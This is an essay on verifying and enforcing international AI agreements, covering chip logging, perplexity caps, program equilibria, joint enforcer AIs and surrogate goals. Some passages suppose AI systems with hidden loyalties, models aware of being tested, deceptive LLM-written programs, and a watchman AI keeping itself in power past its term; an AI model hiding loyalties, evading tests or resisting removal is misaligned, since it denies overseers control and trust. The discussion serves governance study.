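Chips that logged their own activity would make the accounting much more precise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes FlexHEG, a design in which a second processor in a tamper-proof case records how much computing an AI chip does and which data it uses. But China would have to be confident that an American supplier had not hidden anything in the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this problem by recording the traffic into and out of a group of chips, but the design is only schematic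 so far.

Hardware that limits its own use is further off. Buterin proposes chips that stop working without weekly approval from three international bodies. His plan would need something like the shared control of training runs that *Hardware-Level Governance* considers. Nobody has built a prototype of this shared control or settled what should happen when one of the parties doesn't respond. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can concentrate power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of verification for enforcement.

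Of the ways to check promises, reporting by people is the most ready for use. Any one person could act alone to report a breach that no device was in place to detect. If each of 200 employees on a secret project had a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, there would be an 87 percent chance each year that at least one did. Automation would weaken this method, because if AI systems did most of the work and only 20 people knew about the project, the chance would fall to 18 percent.

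Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of checks, three that rely on chips or devices and three that rely on people. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of exposing a breach, the six together would have a 98 percent chance. But devices attached to known chips can't reveal a hidden data center. If only the three layers that rely on people could reveal one, the chance would be 87.5 percent, below the 91 percent that a party with G ten times L requires. Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually be confident in verification, but that without much more research and testing, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers.

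Diplomacy is at an earlier stage than the technology. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how the two countries could use lessons from past cooperation to check shared AI commitments. An incident channel could help prevent a mistaken attack, but it doesn't let either side inspect the other.

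### Could a treaty limit how capable AI becomes?

Inspectors can measure computing, but what governments fear is capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The measurement applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, then

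log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own test. He suggests that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

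In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit 0.05 below its current score in about four months instead of more than two years, leaving very little time to negotiate.

Companies' scores are hard to compare because they depend on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose the values of −ln(p) for a passage add up to 120 for two equally good models. If one model divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, they score 0.8 and 0.6. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. This seems fixable, for example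 by dividing by the number of letters instead and testing every company on the same text.

Leaving out the later stages of training is a much more serious fault. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although they were almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability.

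Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using the proposed one as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, lists them. The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. A company could make its score worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. And companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing AI that departs from what humans intend. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

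*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easy cheating could be. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might need to read the training methods and data to catch subtler ones. Companies have so far published test scores to show how strong their models are, but under a limit they would want their models to look weak. That problem would also affect Kaplan's additional measures.

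Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using, which would shorten the breakout time. If a forbidden training run takes 180 days today and better methods make it three times as efficient, it will take 60 days, even if nobody has broken the agreement before then. They still think the limit would do more good than harm, because it would provide more time, and governments or companies could improve the limit later.

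For now, a cap on computing looks like the better treaty term, since outsiders can count chips and measure power. The cap would need frequent revision as methods improved. OpenAI's leaders endorsed capability limits on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

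### Programs that read each other's code

Rivals might need less inspection if each could make its restraint depend automatically on the other's. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, showed in *Program equilibrium* (2004) how this could work between computer programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

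Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a "program equilibrium". Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

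CliqueBot is too fragile for governments, because it would defect against an equally cooperative program with one extra space in its code. Later researchers designed more flexible programs:

- **Proof:** A program called DupocBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies seem likely to wait for each other forever. But a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that if they can search long enough, each finds the proof, and both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that an opponent can never exploit this program.
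- **Simulation:** *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that run their opponents' code. One version cooperates outright 10 percent of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. The outright cooperation stops the simulations from continuing forever. Two copies always cooperate, while a program that always defects gets only 1.4 on average.

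Surprisingly, a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, defects against a copy of itself. By the same theorem, both copies find that proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) gives a series of such results and concludes that researchers still understand these games poorly. A government would therefore be reckless to let such a program control its weapons.

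*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* had language models write the programs. Some wrote cooperative programs, some wrote programs that pursued the highest payoff, and some wrote deceptive ones. Being able to read a program therefore doesn't guarantee that you will understand what it does. A modern AI system is far harder to read than these short programs because its behavior depends on billions of numbers. A government would also need to know that the code it read was the code its rival actually ran, which brings back all the problems of inspecting hardware.

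### The race to commit first

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. Suppose two governments are dividing the resources of the solar system, worth 100 in total. Each could hand the negotiation to an AI that nobody can reprogram and that will never accept less than 70. If one government does this first and proves it, the other's best choice is to take 30. If both do it before seeing what the other has done, their demands add up to 140 and no deal is possible.

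Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described this problem in 2019 as a commitment race. A threat of this kind works only if the other side can see that it is binding, so the openness that lets two CliqueBots cooperate also rewards whoever makes a binding demand first. The fastest way to commit is to do so before thinking much, so a government could enter a long reflection with its demands already fixed by the values it was supposed to reconsider.

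A government could refuse in advance to give in to anyone who commits early, which would remove the reward for committing first. But the refusal is itself an early commitment, and two governments with different ideas of a fair division might both refuse to move. It would be safer to require human approval before any AI negotiator could bind its country, and to make every commitment expire after a year, like MacAskill's temporary constitution. Even then, neither side could be certain that the other hadn't already built a negotiator that its own government couldn't overrule.

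### AI as mediator and inspector

AI could also help people reach agreements while leaving the decision to them. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had groups of British people discuss divisive political questions. An AI system read their opinions and drafted statements that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The advantage was modest, and the participants had far less at stake than countries negotiating over their survival.

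An AI mediator might also reduce the bluffing that Fearon blames for some wars. Both governments could tell it in confidence the least they would accept, and it could reveal only whether a deal was possible. But each would still have a reason to exaggerate its demands. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, when two parties' limits are private, no bargaining procedure can secure every deal that would benefit both without an outside subsidy. Verifying each side's strength would help more than improving the mediator.

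Inspection may be a better use of AI. A developer won't show its best model to a rival's experts, because they can't forget what they have seen. An AI inspector could examine the model inside the developer's building. It would answer one question both sides had agreed on, such as whether the training data included weapons designs, and then be erased.

Both governments would first have to trust the AI inspector. Whoever built it might have trained it to serve one side, and tests might not reveal this. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim, Pachocki expects current methods of auditing AI to become less effective as models improve, and models to become more aware of being tested. An older, simpler inspector that both sides had studied for years would therefore be a wiser choice than the most capable one available. Even a trustworthy inspector could identify exactly which model a country had trained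 and still misjudge how that model would behave outside the test.

### What inspectors can't find

At a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Inspectors might one day confirm that an officer has to approve every strike, but they could not easily tell whether the officer considered the decision or approved whatever the machine recommended.

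The same difficulty applies to a government's purposes. A large data center used to design medicines today could be used to plan a coup next year, with the same chips and perhaps the same model. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection could make staff interviews more useful, but that governments could abuse it. A ruler could use a reliable lie detector to find every disloyal official. Even officials who honestly promised restraint could not guarantee that their successors would keep the promise.

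Secret values are even harder to check. During a long reflection, a government might join every debate and admit every inspector after privately deciding what the future should contain. Its chips and training runs would look just like those of an undecided government. It could comply for decades and break the agreement only when its chance of being stopped fell below G/(G + L). A government that cares more about its vision than about anything it could lose has a very large G, so it would break the agreement after a smaller lapse in inspections than a less committed government would.

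## Could rivals build an AI together that holds them to a bargain?

A government with secret aims could satisfy inspectors for decades and break its promise as soon as they became careless. To rule this out, rivals could build an AI together, agree on what it should do, and give it enough power to hold all of them to the bargain. They would then have to check the AI thoroughly once, while building it, instead of checking one another forever.

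The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, started from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but managers may serve themselves instead of the owners. Two AIs could escape that last cost by value merging, which means replacing or binding separate agents with one agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. They might proceed like this:

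1. They negotiate a design for a successor, including how much it should care about each one's goals.
2. They build it at a site that both can watch, and each confirms that the design is the agreed one.
3. They hand over their assets in stages, each sending the next portion only after the other has sent its last.
4. Once the successor holds everything, the original AIs shut down.

Transferring assets to the successor AI in stages limits what a cheat can gain. If two AIs, A and B, each transfer their assets in 100 equal portions, one that stops early gains at most one portion. Some assets, such as sole control of a missile force, can't be divided. For these, the AIs could program the successor to serve only A if B failed to transfer its share, and only B if A failed, so that neither would lose by going first.

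Dai thought it much easier to check a new AI during construction than to prove what code an existing one is running. If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. This weakens the hope that many rival AIs will keep one another in check, because the balance could end by agreement, without a conquest to warn people.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can change their own goals. A group of them could adopt a common goal if a trusted third party verified the change. But the process might stop once only two groups remained, because no third party would be left to verify the change. The United States and China would have the same difficulty.

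### What would the successor want?

In the simplest merger, the successor maximizes

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome satisfies each AI's goals, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Neither AI would accept less than it could get by refusing. An AI able to destroy half of what the other values could therefore demand a larger weight, and would probably get it without attacking anyone. Merging avoids war but still rewards the ability to wage one.

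Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, showed that two rational AIs might refuse such a merger even if it would spare them a war. In the example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other wants to turn it into staples. Each values an outcome at 1 if its product fills at least 60 percent of the universe, and at 0 otherwise.

Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI consider merging into a successor that gives their goals equal weight. The successor would have a 90 percent chance of success if it worked on paperclips and 88 percent if it worked on staples, so it would always make paperclips. The staple AI foresees this and refuses to merge. Both AIs would accept a coin toss, which would give the paperclip AI a 45 percent chance of getting what it wants and the staple AI a 44 percent chance. But in standard decision theory, a coin toss between two options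 is never worth more than the better option, so the successor would skip the toss and make paperclips.

The AIs could instead toss the coin before building the successor and let the result set the weights, but this would work only if the loser couldn't back out. Value systems that each demand most of the world are in much the same position. A lottery might keep the peace among them, but the outcome would then depend on luck rather than on moral reflection.

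### Bets between people who disagree

Dai's other example involves different beliefs. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. The contents are worth 3 to each of them, and an attempt costs a dollar that could otherwise buy something worth 2. Each AI is 90 percent sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own, since 90 percent of 3 is 2.7, which is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance. An attempt would then be worth only 1.35, so the successor would try neither. The AIs would therefore rather stay separate.

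Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how a shared AI should serve parties who disagree about the facts. He looked for policies that nobody could improve for one party without making another worse off. Under any such policy, the AI judges what is good for each party by that party's own beliefs. If each of Dai's AIs paid for its own attempt and kept what it found, a successor following such a policy would try both combinations.

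The policy also has to change the parties' weights as events unfold:

new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that the party gave to what happened

Suppose two countries start with equal weights, and something happens that one of them had given an 80 percent chance and the other 20 percent. Their new weights are 80 and 20 percent. If the same thing keeps happening, the second country soon has almost no influence:

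| Events of this kind | Weight of the better forecaster | Weight of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| 2 | 94 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 | 99.9 percent | 0.1 percent |

Small differences in skill also matter over time. Suppose one country gives a 55 percent chance to events that happen 55 percent of the time, and the other gives them 50 percent. After 1,000 such events, the first would typically have more than 99 percent of the weight.

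Countries might agree to this because each expects to win. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color. But if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

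A party can lose weight in the AI's decisions without losing everything. If half a cake were worth 28 to each of them, both would prefer a guaranteed half, and the robot would split the cake whatever its color. Countries that mainly wanted a secure minimum would therefore bet much less of their influence than countries that wanted the whole world.

A country that has lost its bets may no longer want to honor the agreement. Critch and Russell recognize that such contracts help only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled. If a country's weight had fallen from 50 to 20 percent, but it could still expect 35 percent from a war, it would have good reason to fight. The parties could set a minimum weight that nobody could fall below, but they would have to give up some bets that both wanted. Otherwise, they would have to make the AI too strong for any of them to resist.

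These bets are also flawed for a long reflection because forecasting well doesn't give a country better values. Critch notes that an agent whose goals shifted in this way might feel as if it had found the answer to a moral question. The mathematics doesn't guarantee fairness either, since an AI that served one country and ignored the other would still meet the condition. The countries would therefore have to bargain over the starting weights, and each would be tempted to exaggerate how well it could do alone.

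### A night watchman for the superpowers

Rivals could avoid bargaining over a complete set of values by giving a joint AI a single job they all want done. In July 2025 Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, proposed this in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman's superintelligent AI would do the same among countries, perhaps under a treaty in which the United States and China give up their race. The proposal assumes that developers already know how to make an AI do what they intend.

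| Duty | Neyman's example | What makes it hard to define |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent invasions | It warns Russia not to invade Poland, and if necessary destroys the weapons without injuring anyone | China might sign only if Taiwan were exempt |
| Prevent mass killing | It stops a terrorist from releasing a virus | It has to watch closely enough to find the virus |
| Prevent rival superintelligences | It blocks or audits dangerous training runs | Countries will want powerful AI of their own |
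| Keep space open | It stops Singapore from sending probes to claim part of the galaxy | Somebody must decide when claims may begin |
| Prevent lock-in | It stops a government from using AI to make its rule permanent | Many governments use AI to keep order |
| Prevent extortion | It stops one country from threatening another's religion to get a deal | Most bargaining uses some kind of pressure |

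The watchman would leave ordinary crime to national governments. It would also keep improving itself so it could safely let other AI systems become more capable.

Commenters on the proposal doubt that a major power would give up invasion as a last resort. Neyman is more hopeful, because the American states agreed on a constitution despite bitter disputes over the slave trade and representation. But that constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and ruled out any amendment to allow a ban before then. It also still gives every state an equal vote in the Senate, which no state can lose without its consent. A concession that persuades everyone to sign may be very hard to remove later, even if most people come to think it wrong.

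### Checking for hidden loyalties

Each government would fear that the other had trained a secret loyalty into the jointly built AI. Neyman wants the major powers to agree on a document that sets out the AI's duties, then open the training process so that each can confirm that developers followed the document and added nothing else. He thinks about half that much openness is realistic, with governments mostly but not entirely trusting the process.

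Openness is also risky for the country that is ahead. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that some safety techniques make models more capable. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. By helping to build a safe AI to enforce the bargain, the leading country might give its rival some of the methods behind its lead.

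Even honest developers could produce an AI with wider aims than they intended. One commenter mentions emergent misalignment, a finding that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others. The commenter doubts that a watchman could be politically neutral and would rather divide the work. In Neyman's version, one AI decides what to do, a second checks that the decision falls within the watchman's duties, and a third carries it out.

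Suppose each of these three AIs has a 5 percent chance of a hidden loyalty, and an abuse of power needs the cooperation of all three. If their flaws are independent, the chance of abuse is about 1 in 8,000. If all three come from the same base model, it could be close to 5 percent. Dividing the work also lets any one of the three block an action that the world needs, and if their flaws are independent, there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one is disloyal.

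If the United States and China couldn't trust a single system, each could build its own. The Chinese system would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American system would oversee everyone else. Neyman leaves open what would happen if the American system tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system tried to stop the American one. This arrangement is a balance of power between two AIs, and it would fail if one improved much faster than the other. The two governments would have to keep inspecting both systems, which a joint AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

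### A watchman on every probe

A guard on Earth could not protect distant colonies in time. Forethought points out in an August 2026 essay that news of one galaxy's conquest might take millions of years to reach the next. By comparison, past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months.

Forethought develops a suggestion from the space supplement to *AI 2040*, a detailed plan by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project for the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 (reported in Axios' *First look*, July 2026). Every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent watchman. The watchman would keep a decisive advantage over the colony that the probe founded, and would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. It would protect other colonies' property, prevent torture on a vast scale,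 and stop anyone from building weapons that could destroy the universe, if such weapons are possible. It might also enforce trades between distant colonies. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

The system would have to be in place before the first dangerous probe left, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower any watchman that followed. It would also have to be extremely reliable. A billion galaxies with a million settled star systems each would need a quadrillion watchmen. To keep the expected number of failures to 0.1, each could have at most a one in ten quadrillion chance of ever failing.

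Forethought acknowledges that identical watchmen would share any flaw, so one mistake could expose every colony. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. One design carries a 1 percent chance of losing every colony. Twenty independent designs carry almost no chance of losing them all, but an 18 percent chance of losing some. Twenty designs are better if the damage stays local, but much worse if a single rogue colony could destroy everything.

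Legitimate authorities could send the watchmen new rules, for example after a universal vote, but Forethought doesn't settle who would vote or how. As the universe expands, the most distant colonies will eventually stop receiving messages. The watchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies were too far apart to affect one another. That would end the surveillance but leave nobody to prevent torture inside a galaxy.

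The essay admits that the whole proposal is "a lock-in event". Its writers would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the watchmen could enforce nothing beyond the narrow code. Nobody can give such a guarantee for any advanced AI today, let alone one that must stay reliable for billions of years.

### A guardian under another name?

Neyman's night watchman is a guardian, and one commenter calls its monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism". Supporters can reply that this guardian would be different because the rivals would consent to it, its duties would be narrow, and its power would expire.

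Consent matters because a government that helps design the enforcing AI can refuse terms that would destroy that government. But only the major powers would be able to refuse. Neyman imagines England in 1700 giving each of the other major powers part of Canada in exchange for the Milky Way. He thinks such a treaty should have no force today, because those powers didn't speak for future people and didn't understand what they were giving up. The same objection applies if two frightened governments hurriedly sign a charter for an enforcing AI.

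It is hard to keep a jointly built AI's duties narrow and also have it protect against lock-in. If it only prevented wars, it would shield a tyrant from foreign armies while the tyrant made the regime permanent. To prevent that, it would have to judge how governments treat their own citizens, including whether emergency powers had lasted too long or a ruling party had made itself impossible to remove. It would then be doing most of what people fear from a world government. Limiting its duties also wouldn't limit its power, because it would have to be stronger than every country just to prevent wars.

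Expiry looks more promising, but much depends on the rules for ending the watchman's term. Neyman suggests that changing the watchman's duties, or retiring it, should require a consensus of the major powers, but then a single government that benefited from the watchman could keep it in place forever. Alternatively, the watchman could expire unless the powers renew it.

Suppose five powers vote every ten years on whether to end the watchman, each deciding independently. Each has a 5 percent chance of voting to end it while it is working well and an 80 percent chance if it becomes harmful.

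| Rule | A good watchman lasts 80 years | A harmful one ends at the next vote |
|---|---|---|
| It continues unless all five vote to end it | over 99.9 percent | 33 percent |
| It ends unless three of the five renew it | 99 percent | 94 percent |
| It ends unless four of the five renew it | 85 percent | 99 percent |
| It ends unless all five renew it | 17 percent | over 99.9 percent |

On these figures, renewal by a simple majority looks much better than Neyman's rule, because it is almost as stable and makes a harmful watchman far easier to remove.

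The powers would also need to know what would happen if they let the watchman expire without agreeing on a replacement. A commenter observes that war is now countries' last resort when negotiations fail, so a watchman that banned war would need some other default. Countries might keep what they had on Earth, but nobody owns most of the resources in space, so there is no obvious default there. The powers might have to settle on one before they could agree to build the watchman.

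Every row in the table also assumes that the watchman obeys the vote. Soldiers or foreign armies might remove an ordinary government that refuses to leave office, but they couldn't remove a watchman stronger than all of them together. The powers could keep control of the watchman's data centers and electricity, but then they could disable it whenever they wanted to break the treaty. A watchman strong enough to enforce the treaty could also keep itself in power, so whether it stepped down on its expiry date would depend almost entirely on how well its makers had trained it.

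### Who may correct it?

Governments would want to be able to shut down or change a watchman that went wrong. In 2019 Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that this kind of human control could make it impossible for AIs to merge. Suppose an American AI that American officials can change is considering a merger with a foreign AI that nobody can change. If the officials could also change the merged AI, the other side couldn't be sure that the merged AI would keep the bargain. If they couldn't change it, they would lose control of their own AI by letting it merge.

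Dai considers the ability to merge an important competitive advantage, so AIs that people can correct might lose ground to AIs that nobody can correct. He also rejects Robin Hanson's hope that advanced AIs will respect human property because they need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. AIs that can merge wouldn't need those laws, and people left out of the merger couldn't count on those laws for protection.

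Requiring both governments to approve any change to their joint AI could partly avoid the problem, since neither would gain control over the other's share. But this rule would fail if the AI had a flaw that favored one of them. If it overlooked American violations, for example, the American government could refuse to approve the repair.

The governments could instead agree that both must approve any change but that either may switch the AI off. This would protect each of them against a biased AI, but it would also let a government that had secretly pulled ahead end the agreement when it suited that government best. Requiring a year's notice would help only if the other government could catch up within that year.

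## Can groups with different values trade instead of fighting?

Rivals that can't agree to build a joint AI could still make smaller bargains. Each would keep its own goals and power, and give up something it cares little about in exchange for something it cares about more. Such a bargain is a moral trade if each party judges it an improvement by its own moral views.

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries and doesn't think that animals matter morally. Without changing each other's minds, they agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Paul now raises several hundred dollars a year for the poor by not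 eating meat, and Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals.

Even opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights campaign and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control campaign. Their gifts would largely cancel out. If they both admire the charity Oxfam, each may prefer that it get the $2,000 instead. Similarly, two governments that spend billions promoting rival ideologies may both prefer to spend that money on something they both value.

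Such trades are still rare. Before the 2012 American election, a website called Repledge planned to pair off donations to the two main parties and send the money to charities instead. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of unsettled legal questions.

### Trusting the other side

Victoria needs to be confident that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust. She could check on him now and then, or they could each deposit money that they would lose if they cheated. Governments making this kind of trade would need inspections.

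She also needs counterfactual trust, which is confidence that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. No contract or inspector can establish that, and Paul may not know himself. A government could similarly demand payment for canceling a weapon it had already decided to cancel.

Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest over a short period, such as a year, because people can't predict what they would otherwise be doing decades from now. Factual trust improves when the parties expect to deal with each other many times, because a party that cheats loses the later deals. Short agreements that both sides expect to renew therefore look better than one permanent bargain. Victoria and Paul's agreement is like this because either can end it at any time.

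### When trade gives both sides nearly everything

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes a much larger trade. Most people might be content with a society that is excellent by ordinary standards and fits inside the Milky Way. A minority might want to create as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, both would get almost everything they wanted.

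Suppose the majority are "homebodies", who value the whole Milky Way at 99 and all the other galaxies together at 1. The minority are "expanders", who value the other galaxies together at 100 and the Milky Way at almost nothing, because it is only one galaxy among a great many. At first, each group owns the same share of every galaxy.

| Share owned by homebodies and expanders | Value to each without trade | Value to each after a full swap |
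|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 percent | 50 and 50 | 99 and 100 |
| 95 and 5 percent | 95 and 5 | 99 and 100 |
| 99 and 1 percent | 99 and 1 | 99 and 100 |

In the last row the homebodies only break even, so the expanders need a share of at least 1 percent to buy all the distant galaxies. With half a percent, they could still get about half of them. A small group with unusual values could therefore do very well without conquering anyone, provided it owned something to begin with and the others respected its ownership.

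### When there is nothing to swap

This trade is possible because the homebodies are easy to satisfy. If both groups wanted as many galaxies as they could get, and valued the last one as much as the first, neither would have anything to offer the other. Similar values can even make trade harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two believers who both care about worship but follow different gods. Either could probably strike a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other believer.

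Sometimes two groups can share the same resources. If one wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, they might create people who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group considered this society 90 percent as good as its own ideal. Each would then get 90 percent of the value it could get from the whole universe, compared with 50 percent if they divided the universe in half. But the more demanding each ideal is, the less likely any one society is to come close to both.

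Trade is also difficult for a group that wants something never to happen. People who want nobody to be tortured anywhere can't be satisfied with a region of their own, so they need every ruler's agreement. If each of 20 rulers independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting their offer, the chance that all 20 accept is only 36 percent, and the last to agree can demand the most. Trade is easier when the other side hardly cares about the issue. Most people may be indifferent to the welfare of digital minds, for example, and a minority who care about it might persuade them to improve it by offering a little in return.

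A majority with absolute demands can impose them instead of trading. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that the law might ban what a minority values most. It gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have banned. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could see this as a ban on the best things money can buy.

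### Threats against what others value

The ability to bargain also makes extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob pays her. An ordinary trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never met, but Bob will probably wish that Alice didn't exist, whether or not he pays.

Let p be the chance that Bob pays, M the amount he would pay, and c what it costs Alice to carry out the threat. If she has bound herself to carry it out whenever he refuses, she gains on average

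p × M − (1 − p) × c

so the threat is profitable when

p > c / (M + c)

If the cruelty costs Alice 1 and Bob would pay 10 to prevent it, she profits from threatening it if he gives in more than 9 percent of the time. If he cared ten times as much and would pay 100, the threshold would fall to 1 percent. The most compassionate groups are therefore the best targets for threats, and have to refuse most reliably to discourage them.

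Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Threats that were carried out could do far more damage. Suppose 1 percent of all resources went into carrying out threats, and each unit of the resulting suffering outweighed 100 units of happiness. Even if the other 99 percent produced only happiness, the world would be worse than an empty one.

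Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether trade would achieve most of the value the future could have. Their answer depends heavily on threats and on which moral view is correct.

| The correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody can make such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness has an upper limit, and bad things don't weigh much more than good ones | Likely | Likely |
| Goodness has an upper limit, and bad things can outweigh it | Unlikely, and the result may be worse than nothing | Much more hopeful |
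| Extra resources always add as much value as earlier ones | Unlikely, unless the view combines unusually well with others | Still unlikely |

These are broad judgments, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely. They point out that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage them. They also doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. A group that expected to gain from extortion would have a reason to refuse.

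### Giving threats a harmless target

Bob could bind himself never to give in. This would work if every possible extortionist believed him, but someone who had already made a binding threat might carry it out anyway, which is the danger of any commitment race.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes another defense. Bob gives the AI that negotiates for him a surrogate goal, an extra concern about something that doesn't matter to him, in the hope that threats will target it instead of what he does care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob's AI cares as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as it does about preventing the advertisements. Alice can therefore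 threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If Bob's AI refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

They tested whether language models could behave this way in 101 scenarios, each of which paired an ordinary threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods did much better. One was to train the model on suitable examples. The other was to split the job into three separate requests:

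1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat that Alice would otherwise have made.
3. The model answers the rewritten threat without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals.

The three-request method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior. But the models only had to choose between giving in and refusing, and nobody was trying to outwit them. In a real dispute, Alice would have to believe that Bob's AI cared equally about both threats. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that the two sides often won't know how attractive the other finds each kind of threat.

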